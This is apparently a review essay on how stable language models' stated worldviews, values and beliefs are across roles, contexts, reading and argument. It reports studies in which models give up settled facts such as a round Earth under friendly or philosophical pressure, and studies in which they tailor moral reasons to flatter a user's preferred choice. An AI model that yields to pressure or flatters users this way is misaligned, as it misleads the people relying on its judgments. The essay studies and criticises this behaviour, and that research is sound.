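On the Primals Inventory, the models scored below the human average on all four scales, with the largest gap on "alive". The paper calls this a darker worldview, but that seems too strong. To score high on "alive", a model has to agree that "The universe needs me for something important" and that everything happens on purpose. One of the "safe" statements is that most situations are totally safe. Someone who rejects all three statements may just be sceptical or careful.

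When the researchers reworded all 18 statements and repeated the test, the models' average scores changed by only 0.15 points.

### Four jobs and a contemplative prompt

The researchers then gave each model one of four identities in the system prompt: an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. The first two had no effect on the Primals scores, and the two tax identities had small effects. When given the tax-evasion identity, models on average rated the world as less good and less safe, but more alive.

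Answers to the worldview questions changed more. The "AI agent" and "philosopher" roles changed the fewest positions, "tax accountant" changed more, and "tax evader" changed the most, especially on moral and social questions. Both tax roles made the models more likely to put human interests before those of other living things. In the "tax accountant" role, the models also favoured hierarchical authority.

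These changes look like attempts to play a character. A tax evader probably does think less about the biosphere than the average assistant, so it makes some sense for a model asked to speak as one to answer that way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the role in all 173 recorded attempts to give it the Primals Inventory as a tax evader, objecting that it was not one.

Giving the models the role of a philosopher moved them toward the view that reality has a spiritual dimension, although physicalism about the mind is more popular among philosophers than its rivals. The models may have been imitating a popular idea of a philosopher. Or the role could have made them read the options more carefully. The questionnaire's only alternative was that nothing exists except ordinary matter and energy, which a philosopher who believes that numbers exist would also reject.

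A longer prompt, of 171 words, described an outlook instead of a job. It set out four contemplative principles: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality (roughly, that self and world are not separate) and boundless care. The researchers measured its effect with Hedges' *g*, which divides an average change by a standard deviation and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The prompt raised the "safe" score (*g* = 0.58) and the "alive" score (*g* = 0.63), bringing the models closer to the human average.

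The prompt also shifted more than half of the positions in the worldview survey. The models became more likely to say that truth is relative, that nature is conscious and that all behaviour is determined. They became less likely to say that people have an innate inclination to evil, or that achievement gives life its purpose. These changes roughly match the views in the prompt, so the models could have been treating it as a premise. In Cohen's sense, they would then have accepted those views for the length of a conversation without coming to believe them.

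### Conversations between copies of a model

In the next test, two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!". Their prompt described them as AI agents with complete freedom to explore any topic, and didn't tell them what to think. Six of the models had five of these conversations each. The researchers then put a finished conversation before each survey question.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen drifted within the first half of the conversation into what Anthropic has called the "spiritual bliss" state. They thanked each other and wrote in an increasingly abstract, meditative style. During part of one Claude conversation, both copies wrote little more than stage directions about peaceful silence. GPT-4.1 nano and Grok mostly stayed out of this state. One Grok conversation ended with appeals in a lawsuit, apparently about a flood.

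After these conversations, all four Primals scores rose toward the human average, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. In the worldview survey, the models moved toward moral relativism, determinism, and the views that truth is relative and nature is conscious, and away from explaining things by their mechanisms. The opening prompt alone had some effect, but the full conversation moved more positions and moved them further.

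The shift on morality is hard to justify. The survey question is whether there are objective moral truths that apply in every culture, or whether moral standards are cultural products that no external standard can judge. Sixty messages of small talk and mysticism contain few reasons to move from the first view to the second. However, the answer options leave out views such as error theory, so a model that rejects both must still pick one, and its pick may be easy to change.

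The shift on free will is less clear. The options are that free will is real for at least some behaviour and that all behaviour is determined. A compatibilist can accept both, so a model with that view could change its answer without changing its position. All five models that took the PhilPapers survey in January 2025 chose compatibilism.

Some of the changes also fit together. A model that comes to see all truth as relative ought to see moral truth that way too, and the average answers moved toward both views. The rise of determinism alongside the decline of mechanism looks odder, but the question about mechanism is about which kind of explanation is most illuminating, not whether causes determine events. The conversations may therefore have moved the models from one fairly coherent outlook to another, which would be a failure of stability more than of consistency.

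It is unclear how widely these results apply. The researchers gave each model the worldview survey ten times, but always after the same conversation, so the repetitions show how consistent its answers are after that conversation, not how they would differ after another one. Answers moved away from free will after conversations that reached the bliss state, but those conversations came mostly from different models than the ones that didn't reach it, so the bliss state may not have caused the shift.

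Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to its conversation differently. It answered all 42 worldview questions without the conversation and none after it. The reason it gave was that the discussion had established how uncertain it was about its own nature, and that choosing a position would be "performing certainty".

The researchers also checked whether the models' behaviour changed along with their stated views. Across the identity and contemplative prompts, models that moved toward moral relativism tended to respond safely to harmful requests more often (a correlation of 0.66). They also tended to refuse more harmless requests (0.53), so the first correlation may reflect general caution more than any conclusion the models drew from relativism. That correlation was also the strongest of the 39 tested, which makes it more likely to be due to chance.

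### Before and after post-training

The researchers gave the Primals Inventory to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B to find out where the answers come from. One was trained only to predict the next word, and the other also had Meta's post-training. The pretrained version scored within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", and just below it for "enticing". The post-trained version scored significantly lower on the first three and about the same on "enticing". *Worldviews in Large Language Models* suggests that training a model to anticipate harm may lead it to describe the world as less safe and less good.

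That is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. The pretrained version answered less consistently, so the researchers tested it 20 times instead of ten. Random answers can also resemble human ones on this questionnaire. A respondent who picked ratings at random would average 2.5 on every scale. That is less than one standard deviation below the human average for "safe" (2.88) and "alive" (3.01), and slightly more than one below it for "good". Random answers would fall well below the human range for "enticing", where the pretrained model came close, so its answers probably weren't entirely random. But randomness may account for part of the resemblance.

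The format also differed between the two versions. The assistant received each statement as a normal chat message, while the pretrained model had to continue a plain transcript between a user and an assistant. A model that continues text might answer as a typical survey respondent would, so a human-like score might show only that it imitates people well. The researchers compared only one pair of models, using only the Primals Inventory. The result is some evidence that post-training changes how a model describes the world, but it doesn't show whether post-training also changes answers about truth, free will or the basis of morality.

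### Choosing while writing a news story or a Reddit post

Companies often use models for tasks that involve value judgments without giving them a character. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task affects the judgment. They had five models choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no task. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and two sizes of Llama. Each usually reasoned briefly before choosing.

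In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs. Four of the questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two were more factual: which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. For every model, question and pair of tasks, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between the two tasks by more than chance, and found that they did in 37% of cases. They tried other changes only on Llama 70B. Its choices differed in 37% of cases when they changed the task, 10% when they reworded the prompt and 5% when they changed the temperature. Since this kind of test finds a difference by chance about 5% of the time, temperature had no clear effect.

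The task affected answers to the factual questions almost as often (31%) as answers on matters of taste (40%), but the effects were smaller. The gap in average rank between richer "Global North" countries and "Global South" countries varied between tasks by 1.9 places for matters of taste and 0.4 for the factual questions. All the models were relatively favourable to the South when writing a vlog and to the North when they had no task.

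The second experiment is closer to ethics. The models chose between pairs from a list of 50 outcomes, including a nuclear war, receiving a dollar, saving 100 dogs and preventing a death in a given region. Trhlik and colleagues used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome. They set the utility of "no change" at zero.

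The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of tasks, where 1 means the same order. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and comparisons within a subject could change considerably. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in each of six world regions, out of seven. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other tasks.

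The paper also reports "exchange rates", meaning how many units of one outcome are worth one of another. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. When one outcome is nearly neutral, small changes in its utility can change the rate a lot. Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 2 in two tasks, while receiving $100 has a utility of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. The rate falls from 20 to about 7. Comparing the highest and lowest of five rates also exaggerates the typical difference between two tasks, which was a factor of 1.55. The value of a life relative to a large sum of money, such as $1 million, is a more meaningful measure, and it varied by a factor of about 1.9.

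Reasoning seems to enlarge some of these differences. The median variation in Qwen's exchange rates was 2.33 with reasoning and 1.36 when it had to choose immediately. A model that reasons in the role of a Reddit poster has more opportunity to reach the conclusion a Reddit poster would. In the country experiment, however, the task affected Llama 70B's choices in 41 of 60 comparisons without reasoning and 22 with it. Its immediate answers were less noisy, so differences were easier to detect.

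Writing a vlog doesn't change what a life is worth, so a model reporting its own values should have given the same answer. The model might instead have chosen the option that would make a better vlog, or guessed what the user would want to say in one. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations from a change in the model's own preferences.

They also argue that asking the question without a task is just another context, and often an unusual one. That is a good reason not to assume that the answer will hold in other settings. But this answer may still be a better guide to the model's view than the others, because the model only has to choose, while with the other prompts it has to choose as part of a piece of writing.

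### Ranking models in different contexts

Researchers may also want to know whether a claim such as "Claude is more agreeable than Llama" holds in every context. In a smaller experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write on 100 topics for the same five tasks, and used software to score the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. They then ranked the models on each trait and measured the agreement between the five rankings with Kendall's *W*:

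W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings (five) and n is the number of models (nine). Each model's total is the sum of its five ranks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If all five rankings are the same, the totals are 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 45, so S is 1,500 and W is 1. If every model has the same total, W is 0.

The average W was 0.66, ranging from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise. That average corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.6 between two of the rankings, so a model that ranks first in news articles may well not rank first in vlogs.

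The researchers also divided the variation in scores into three parts. On average, differences between models accounted for 40%, differences between tasks for another 40%, and interaction for the remaining 20%. Interaction means that the task affected some models differently from others. For example, if vlogs made every model's writing more joyful by the same amount, that would be a task effect, and the models' ranking would not change. If vlogs made Claude's writing more joyful and Llama's less joyful, that would be interaction.

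It is easy to read too much into these results. The median score differed from that of a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points, and tiny differences can reorder nearly tied models. The experiment also measured the tone of essays on subjects such as physics and law, not the models' views. The correlation of 0.96 between utility rankings is better evidence about values.

### Political positions in assigned roles

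Political answers also look steadier overall than in detail. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, decide cases as Supreme Court justices and answer 46 survey questions as voters. They placed the models on the same liberal–conservative scales as real legislators, justices and voters. Their conclusions were broadly the same when they repeated the analysis with different wording or without the roles.

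A conclusion about a model's overall position can hold even when many of its individual answers change. If removing the role makes a model vote more liberally on 50 bills and more conservatively on 50 others, its overall position will barely move, although 100 votes have changed.

Aldahoul and colleagues report high agreement between repeated runs, with a median Fleiss' kappa above 0.95. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

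κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce, and Fleiss' kappa does the same for more than two sets. If two sets of yes-or-no answers agree 90% of the time and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Because the researchers set the temperature to zero, a value above 0.95 is less impressive here than it looks, and it tells us little about how the answers would vary with sampling or between roles.

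A model could be to the left of strong Democrats on some issues and to the right of strong Republicans on others. Aldahoul and colleagues call this ideological inconsistency, but the views need not contradict each other. A person can consistently favour both high taxes and strict policing. Aldahoul and colleagues also caution that a model has no single underlying ideology, only a range of answers that depend on its role and instructions.

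### Reading a book before answering

Unlike a role or a friendly chat, a long document may contain real arguments. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models whether they supported or opposed positions on 51 political issues, such as gun control and abortion. The models then read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive material, such as *The Conservative Mind* or *Development as Freedom*, and answered again. In another version, the models searched the web for material themselves. The researchers also gave them tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a political position. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

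| Model | Answers, after reading | Answers, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

Some of these changes would probably occur if the models answered twice. In the worldview study, which used different questions, models gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt 13% of the time. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the reading mattered, because Geng and colleagues report that stated views moved toward the politics of the text. Research had less effect, perhaps because the software collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

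The models' training data probably already includes well-known political books, or at least discussions of them. A good book can reasonably change a reader's mind, but we would not expect someone who had already studied both sides to adopt the politics of whichever book they had just reread.

To see what caused the changes, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most similar to each survey topic. On a selection of ten topics and three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers both after reading the full text and after reading it with up to 200 relevant sentences removed. They conclude that the overall slant of a text matters more than specific information about the topic. However, Grok also changed 90% of its answers when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences, so either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was apparently enough to change its answers. The rest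 may also contain relevant arguments, because a general argument for tradition applies to many issues that it never mentions.

In a separate test, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%, but they changed similar shares of their actions (40.6% and 40.0%). A researcher who only asked Claude for its opinion would therefore have underestimated how much the debate affected its choices. In longer persuasive conversations, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

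## Arguing against the model's answer

A user who disagrees with a model can give it reasons or just pressure it, for example by insisting or by asking for its trust. Counting how often the model changes its answer doesn't show whether it dogmatically resists good arguments or gives way to any objection because it has no view of its own. A model that reverses itself in 30% of debates might have met good arguments in exactly those debates, or it might do so 30% of the time whatever the user says. To find out which, a researcher has to measure the effect of good reasons separately from the effect of pressure.

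### Pressure against settled facts

The simplest approach is to pressure a model without giving it good reasons to change its answer. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five settled facts: the Earth is round, astronauts landed on the Moon, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They never offered specific evidence against any of these.

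They chose these facts because other beliefs depend on them, though much less depends on Madrid's status than on arithmetic. People tend to keep such beliefs even when they lose an argument. Someone shown a persuasive algebraic proof that 2 + 2 = 5 will assume it contains a mistake, such as a hidden division by zero, even if they can't find it.

Each conversation began with a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, which the model rejected. The researchers then used four kinds of challenge, choosing what to say next partly based on the model's replies. Some challenges questioned whether a program trained on text can know anything. Others appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust the user over its training data. The researchers also extended the model's small concessions to the fact itself, or criticised its way of arguing instead of answering its arguments. They counted a model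 as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment, but not if it merely admitted uncertainty.

The first round tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eight gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or trust were enough to persuade each one. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with eight newer models. Some, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted the early challenges and rejected their premises, but eventually gave in to the philosophical ones. A model would typically concede that its confidence only reflected its training data, and later that it therefore could not rule out the false claim. The most resistant models gave in only after the researchers began to criticise their style of argument.

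These results show that a determined user can get a model to give in, but they don't show how often that would happen. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in if it did so even once. A model that gives in one time in ten has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in five independent runs (1 − 0.9⁵). The researchers also refined their challenges as they went, to find ones that worked. The number of turns before a model gave in is only a rough measure of its resistance, because later challenges depended on earlier replies.

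Counting suspended judgment together with endorsement hides an important difference. If a program that learned everything from text can't know anything, it should suspend judgment about whether the Earth is round or flat. A model that suspends judgment has at least followed the sceptical argument, but one that calls the Earth flat has reached a conclusion the argument doesn't support. Some models called it flat, including GPT-4o, which agreed after a plea for trust and explained day and night by a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Drawing out a view's consequences is part of being committed to it, but GPT-4o did this with a view it had rejected earlier in the same conversation.

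When the models gave in, none kept the belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. Sokol and colleagues conclude that models treat settled facts the way people treat contested claims, defending them for as long as they have a reply. The researchers didn't try the same script on people, so the contrast with human behaviour is only a prediction.

A response that counts as a failure here may be reasonable on a contested question. Someone who believes in free will and can't answer a strong objection should usually become less confident. The challenge about training data is also stronger on such a question. A model trained on text describing a flat Earth would probably call the Earth flat, but the actual text describes a round Earth because people have measured it. A model's compatibilism might depend on which philosophers wrote the most, and there is no measurement to correct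 them. That is a reason for the model to be less confident in compatibilism, but not to adopt the opposite view. Sokol and colleagues did not test moral or political claims, so their results don't show how models respond to challenges on them. A model that gives up arithmetic under pressure would probably give up compatibilism too, but one that defends arithmetic might not defend compatibilism.

### Reasons and pressure in moral dilemmas

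In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) gave models reasons as well as pressure. They used 200 dilemmas, half from everyday life and half about what an AI agent should do in a risky situation. Each dilemma came with one reason for an act and one against it. In one dilemma, a user on a tight budget needs supplies for a charity event, and the cheap ones come from sweatshops.

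The researchers define a morally robust model as one that changes its judgment in response to new relevant considerations, but not in response to irrelevant remarks, the user's own opinion, the order of the reasons, or whether the reasons come in one message or two. They varied all of these in 48,000 simulated conversations with four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each answer from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

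All four models ignored a remark about the weather and responded at least somewhat to relevant considerations, but none met every criterion. The table shows the factor by which three of the changes multiplied the odds that a model would judge the act more favourably. These factors are derived from the paper's statistical estimates, and a factor of 1 means no effect.

| Change | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
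|---|---|---|---|---|
| User favours the act instead of opposing it | 1.85 | 1.77 | 1.61 | 1.02 |
| Reason for the act comes second instead of first, in separate messages | 1.66 | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.48 |
| Reason for the act comes second instead of first, in one message | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The user's opinion influenced every model except Claude, but it moved the other three models' judgments by only 0.04 to 0.13 points on average. A relevant new consideration moved judgments by up to 0.66 points. A user's opinion can also be relevant. When a couple asks whether to use a surrogate mother, good advice should take account of how they feel about it. But it is harder to see why wanting to buy sweatshop goods would make buying them more acceptable.

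After a user gave an opinion, the models also wrote more passages justifying that user's choice, for example by suggesting ways to see it that would ease the user's conscience. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy, because the model adapts its reasons as well as its verdict. The problem is visible when the same model gives users with opposite opinions equally sensible reasons for opposite choices. Someone who reads only one of these conversations may find the reasons sensible.

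On average, the order of the two reasons mattered only when they came in separate messages, and then the later one had more influence. A reason that a user raises late may look like a hint about the answer they want, so some of this effect could also be sycophancy. Changing the order reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, and splitting the reasons between messages reversed it in 10% to 24%. The researchers ran each conversation only once, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

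Claude was the least influenced by the user's opinion, but also the least responsive to new considerations. Its judgments changed by at most 0.4 points on average in the everyday dilemmas, and by 0.15 when a new consideration favoured the act in a dilemma about AI agents.

One exchange suggests that this isn't simply rigidity. Claude had advised a guest to expose a resort that exploited local people. The guest replied that they were leaving in two hours, that guards would search everyone's devices at the ferry, and that the only rational choice was to drop the matter. Claude told them to stay safe, memorise the details and report the resort from home. This seems better than a reversal, because the new facts were a good reason to delay but not to give up. Gemini 3.1 Pro was instructed to write considerations that would change the other model's mind, but the researchers did not measure how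 persuasive these were. A model that changes its answer less may therefore be rigid, or it may be rejecting weak arguments.

### Open-mindedness or compliance

A much smaller, informal test has the same problem. The experimenter turned ten dilemmas from philosophy and literature into yes-or-no questions and asked Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 72B each question three times. The experimenter then gave a strong argument for the opposite answer and asked again. Of the 90 answers, 11 changed: six from Qwen, five from Llama and none from Mistral.

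Only two cases produced a complete reversal. Qwen first answered that a reckless driver who killed a pedestrian deserved a harsher judgment than an equally reckless driver who did not, but withdrew that answer in all three runs. Llama first approved of an envoy's plan to trick an abandoned veteran out of his bow in order to end a war. It changed its answer every time after an argument that the trick would repeat the original wrong done to the man. The change could reflect open-mindedness, because the argument makes a relevant point about the man's dignity, or compliance, because the argument made clear which answer the user wanted. Llama may also have been reproducing the plot of Sophocles' *Philoctetes*, the source of the case, in which the envoy repents and gives the bow back.

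Pressure alone could produce a few selective reversals, although the experimenter thought that models merely reacting to it would have changed more of their answers. In Huang's model of yes-or-no answers, the same pressure reverses a close decision but not a firm one. Mistral's record is just as ambiguous, because it might have weighed all ten arguments and rejected them, or ignored them.

The same goes for the reported exchange in which GPT-5 defended moral realism and Claude Opus 4.1 defended anti-realism. According to the user, Opus eventually conceded. Perhaps GPT-5 had the better argument, but Opus might have conceded to any confident opponent. The user could have checked by starting a new chat, asking Opus to defend realism and having GPT-5 argue against it. If Opus had given up realism too, its first concession would have been weak evidence that GPT-5 had the better argument.

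### A test that separates reasons from pressure

A researcher could tell the two readings apart by writing good and bad arguments for both sides of a question. A good argument against moral realism is that natural selection can explain moral feelings without moral facts. A bad one is that people disagree about morality, so there are no moral facts. This fails because people have also disagreed about matters of fact, such as the age of the Earth. A good argument for realism is that the usual objections to moral facts would also rule out facts about what people ought to believe. A bad one is that society would collapse without objective morality, so morality must be objective. Realists and anti-realists can agree that the bad arguments fail as stated. All four arguments should be equally long and equally forceful in tone, and in a fifth version the user should only say that they disagree.

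If good arguments move a model 25 percentage points toward the side they support, bad arguments move it 5 points and bare disagreement moves it 2, the model is responding mainly to reasons. A model that moves 30, 28 and 25 points is mostly complying, even though good arguments move it further than they move the first model. A model that moves 2, 1 and 0 points may be dogmatic, or it may already have taken the arguments into account, since its training text probably contains the well-known ones. To help tell which, a researcher could try unfamiliar arguments or check whether the model's reply answers the objection. Testing arguments for both sides matters because a model biased toward realism might accept good arguments for realism and dismiss good ones against it.

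None of the experiments described here does all of this on contested questions, but several do part of it. This is easier on questions with right answers, because the researcher knows which challenges are mistaken. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tests whether models hold firm against false claims about images and whether they accept corrections. After adjustment for answers that change without any challenge, the rate at which models gave in to false claims ranged from 6 to 73 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in least but also accepted the fewest corrections, while Grok 4.6 was similarly firm but accepted substantially more. A simple count of changed answers would have hidden this difference. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) varies how much argument the user provides on factual questions, from full reasoning to just an alternative answer. Researchers could do the same with contested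 questions, though they would still need to compare good reasoning with bad.

On contested questions, experiments usually vary which side an argument supports but not how good the argument is. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports that models agreed more with a claim after supporting arguments and disagreed more after opposing ones. It treats this as a degree of sycophancy, though a reasonable reader might respond the same way. In their debates, Geng and colleagues instructed some persuaders to rely on facts and others to appeal to their opponent's values, but either kind of argument can be good or bad.

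*SWAY* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of pressure alone, because it compares nudges toward a stance with nudges away from it. A positive score means that the model agrees more when nudged toward the stance. On moral conflicts from Reddit, the average score was 0.13 for Claude Sonnet and 0.52 for Mistral. On debate questions, Claude Haiku scored slightly below zero, so it tended to move against the nudge. A model that opposes whatever the user suggests isn't answering independently either, because its answer still depends on the suggestion.

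Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, come closest to controlling for the quality of arguments. They had eight models judge 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer A) to 7 (strongly prefer B), then gave each model an argument for a particular position on that scale. Models moved 30% to 50% of the way toward positions one or two steps from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way toward positions four or more steps away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the persuasiveness of all 546 arguments without knowing these distances. Controlling for the ratings and other features of the arguments changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%, so weaker arguments don't seem to explain most of the effect.

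Wang and Koch regard this decline as a bias inherited from people, since a position isn't false just because it is far from one's own. But part of the decline is arithmetic, because a model that moves one step covers half of a two-step gap but only a quarter of a four-step gap. An argument of a given strength also shouldn't move a firm opponent all the way to the other side. The study doesn't include deliberately bad arguments, and a rating of persuasiveness doesn't show whether an argument is sound.

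In another part of the study, Wang and Koch gave no argument and varied only who had supposedly chosen a position. GPT-4o switched to a position it had not originally preferred in 91% of trials when the prompt called it GPT-4o's own previous answer, 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user, and 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. False claims about a model's own earlier answer worked less often on newer models, succeeding in 12% of trials with GPT-5.4 and 42% with Qwen-3.7-Max, the most susceptible of them.

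Wang and Koch then argued for each model's original answer. Seven of the eight models each kept 26% to 47% of the planted positions, which Wang and Koch interpret as commitment to a newly adopted view. But each challenge was a separate request that repeated the false claim, and the model had no memory of adopting the position, so it may have been responding to the same claim again. Under either explanation, a model can keep a position it never chose, so keeping it against a single argument is weak evidence of commitment.

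Wang and Koch also put models in groups with three copies of themselves. The more capable models tended to keep their initial view when two of the copies opposed it, and some gave way when all three did. Each opponent gave an argument, so a model that faced unanimous opposition had read three arguments against its view and none for it. That might be a reason to reconsider, so giving way was not necessarily conformity.

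Teaching a model to argue well may not make it better at resisting pressure. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on moral questions by rewarding the arguments it judged best. It became more decisive and less affected by the order of the options, but sycophancy remained a problem.

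## Judging evidence and arguments by steady standards

To tell whether a model changed its answer for a good reason, we need to know what it treats as a good reason. If a model gives up compatibilism after a strong objection but keeps it after a weak one, it has applied the same standard both times. Researchers have tested models' standards by giving them conflicting evidence about ordinary facts and by asking them to rate arguments on contested questions.

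### Which source a model believes

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios in which reports conflict, for example about where an object is or who has permission to use it. In one test, one source supports answer A and another supports answer B. Reliable checks had confirmed seven of the first source's eight earlier reports but only four of the second's. The researchers then swapped the two records, left everything else the same, and measured

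Δ = P(B | B's source has the better record) − P(B | A's source has the better record)

where each P is the share of choices that went to B under that condition. The effect is 100 percentage points if the model always sides with the better record, and 0 if the records make no difference. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked which source had the better record, to check that the model had understood the evidence.

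We can estimate how large the effect should be. Suppose that A and B start out equally likely and that each source is as reliable as its record. If A is true, the chance that the better source is right and the other is wrong is 7/8 × 1/2 = 7/16. If B is true, the chance that the better source is wrong and the other is right is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. A is therefore seven times as likely as B, with a probability of 87.5%. The effect would be 100 points for a model that always picks the likelier answer, and 75 points for one that picks each answer with a probability equal to its chance of being true.

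The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The second column shows the percentage of cases in which the model correctly named the source with the better record. The columns after it show how far four changes moved the model's choices, in percentage points. "Independence" is whether reports come from separate observations or from a single one. "Event time" is when the reported event happened. "Text order" is only the order of the reports in the prompt, so its effect should be near zero.

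| Model | Named better source | Source record | Independence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
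| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

These models were almost equally good at naming the better source, but the effect of its record on their choices ranged from negligible to decisive. Zhang and colleagues don't mark either choice as correct because the scenario leaves the conflict unresolved, but ignoring the only thing that changed is hard to justify. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the small effects. In scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B named the better source correctly both times, the record's effect was still only 0.7 points.

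Some of the variation may be legitimate, since models can reasonably differ in how they weigh reliability and independence, as with the criteria for choosing a theory. But the weight a single model gave to some factors also depended on how the researchers arranged the evidence. Independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points in the test shown in the table, but by 42.3 points in another, where two messengers passed on either the same observation or separate ones. This would not be a fault if the model found independence decisive in the second test and outweighed in the first, as it may have. The large effect of text order on Qwen3.5-27B can't be justified in this way.

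The researchers then tried to change how three Qwen models weighed evidence by altering the prompt. Restating the relevant facts raised the effect of the source's record from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. A model with a settled standard should barely have reacted, because the restatement contained no new evidence. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence brought the effect to about 65 points in both models, which is less worrying because the rule specified which standard to use. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below one point throughout, although the rule did make the model more sensitive to independence.

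These results apply only partly to philosophy, because philosophers don't have records of confirmed reports. But it still matters whether sources are independent. If five articles repeat the same objection to dualism, a model that counts them as five objections will overestimate the case against dualism.

### Confidence after good, bad and irrelevant evidence

An earlier study, *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), measured models' confidence instead of their choices. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, against Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities that evidence should raise or lower. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H when P(H | E) is greater than P(H), counts against H when it is smaller, and is irrelevant when the two are equal. The researchers asked the models science, trivia and arithmetic questions, sometimes with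 a passage of evidence, and had them state how confident they were in their answers.

Good evidence raised the models' average confidence on trivia questions, as expected, from 82.7% to 92.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 91.5% to 93.3% for GPT-4o. Irrelevant passages, taken from a different question, lowered it to 69.0% for GPT-3.5 and 87.8% for GPT-4o. This drop could be reasonable, because someone who receives a passage along with a question can reasonably expect it to help. If it doesn't mention the answer they had in mind, they may wonder whether they misunderstood the question. But GPT-3.5 also answered fewer questions correctly with these passages, so at least some of the effect was probably confusion.

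The results for false evidence are harder to interpret. On arithmetic problems, a passage of false statements raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. But a model that reads a wrong solution may adopt the wrong answer, and the researchers recorded its confidence in whatever answer it gave. The two figures may therefore measure confidence in different answers, in which case they don't show whether the model became less confident in its original one. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking about the same answer both times. They could then also use the test on contested questions, for example by asking for a model's confidence in moral realism before and after showing it an argument against that view.

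### Rating arguments on contested questions

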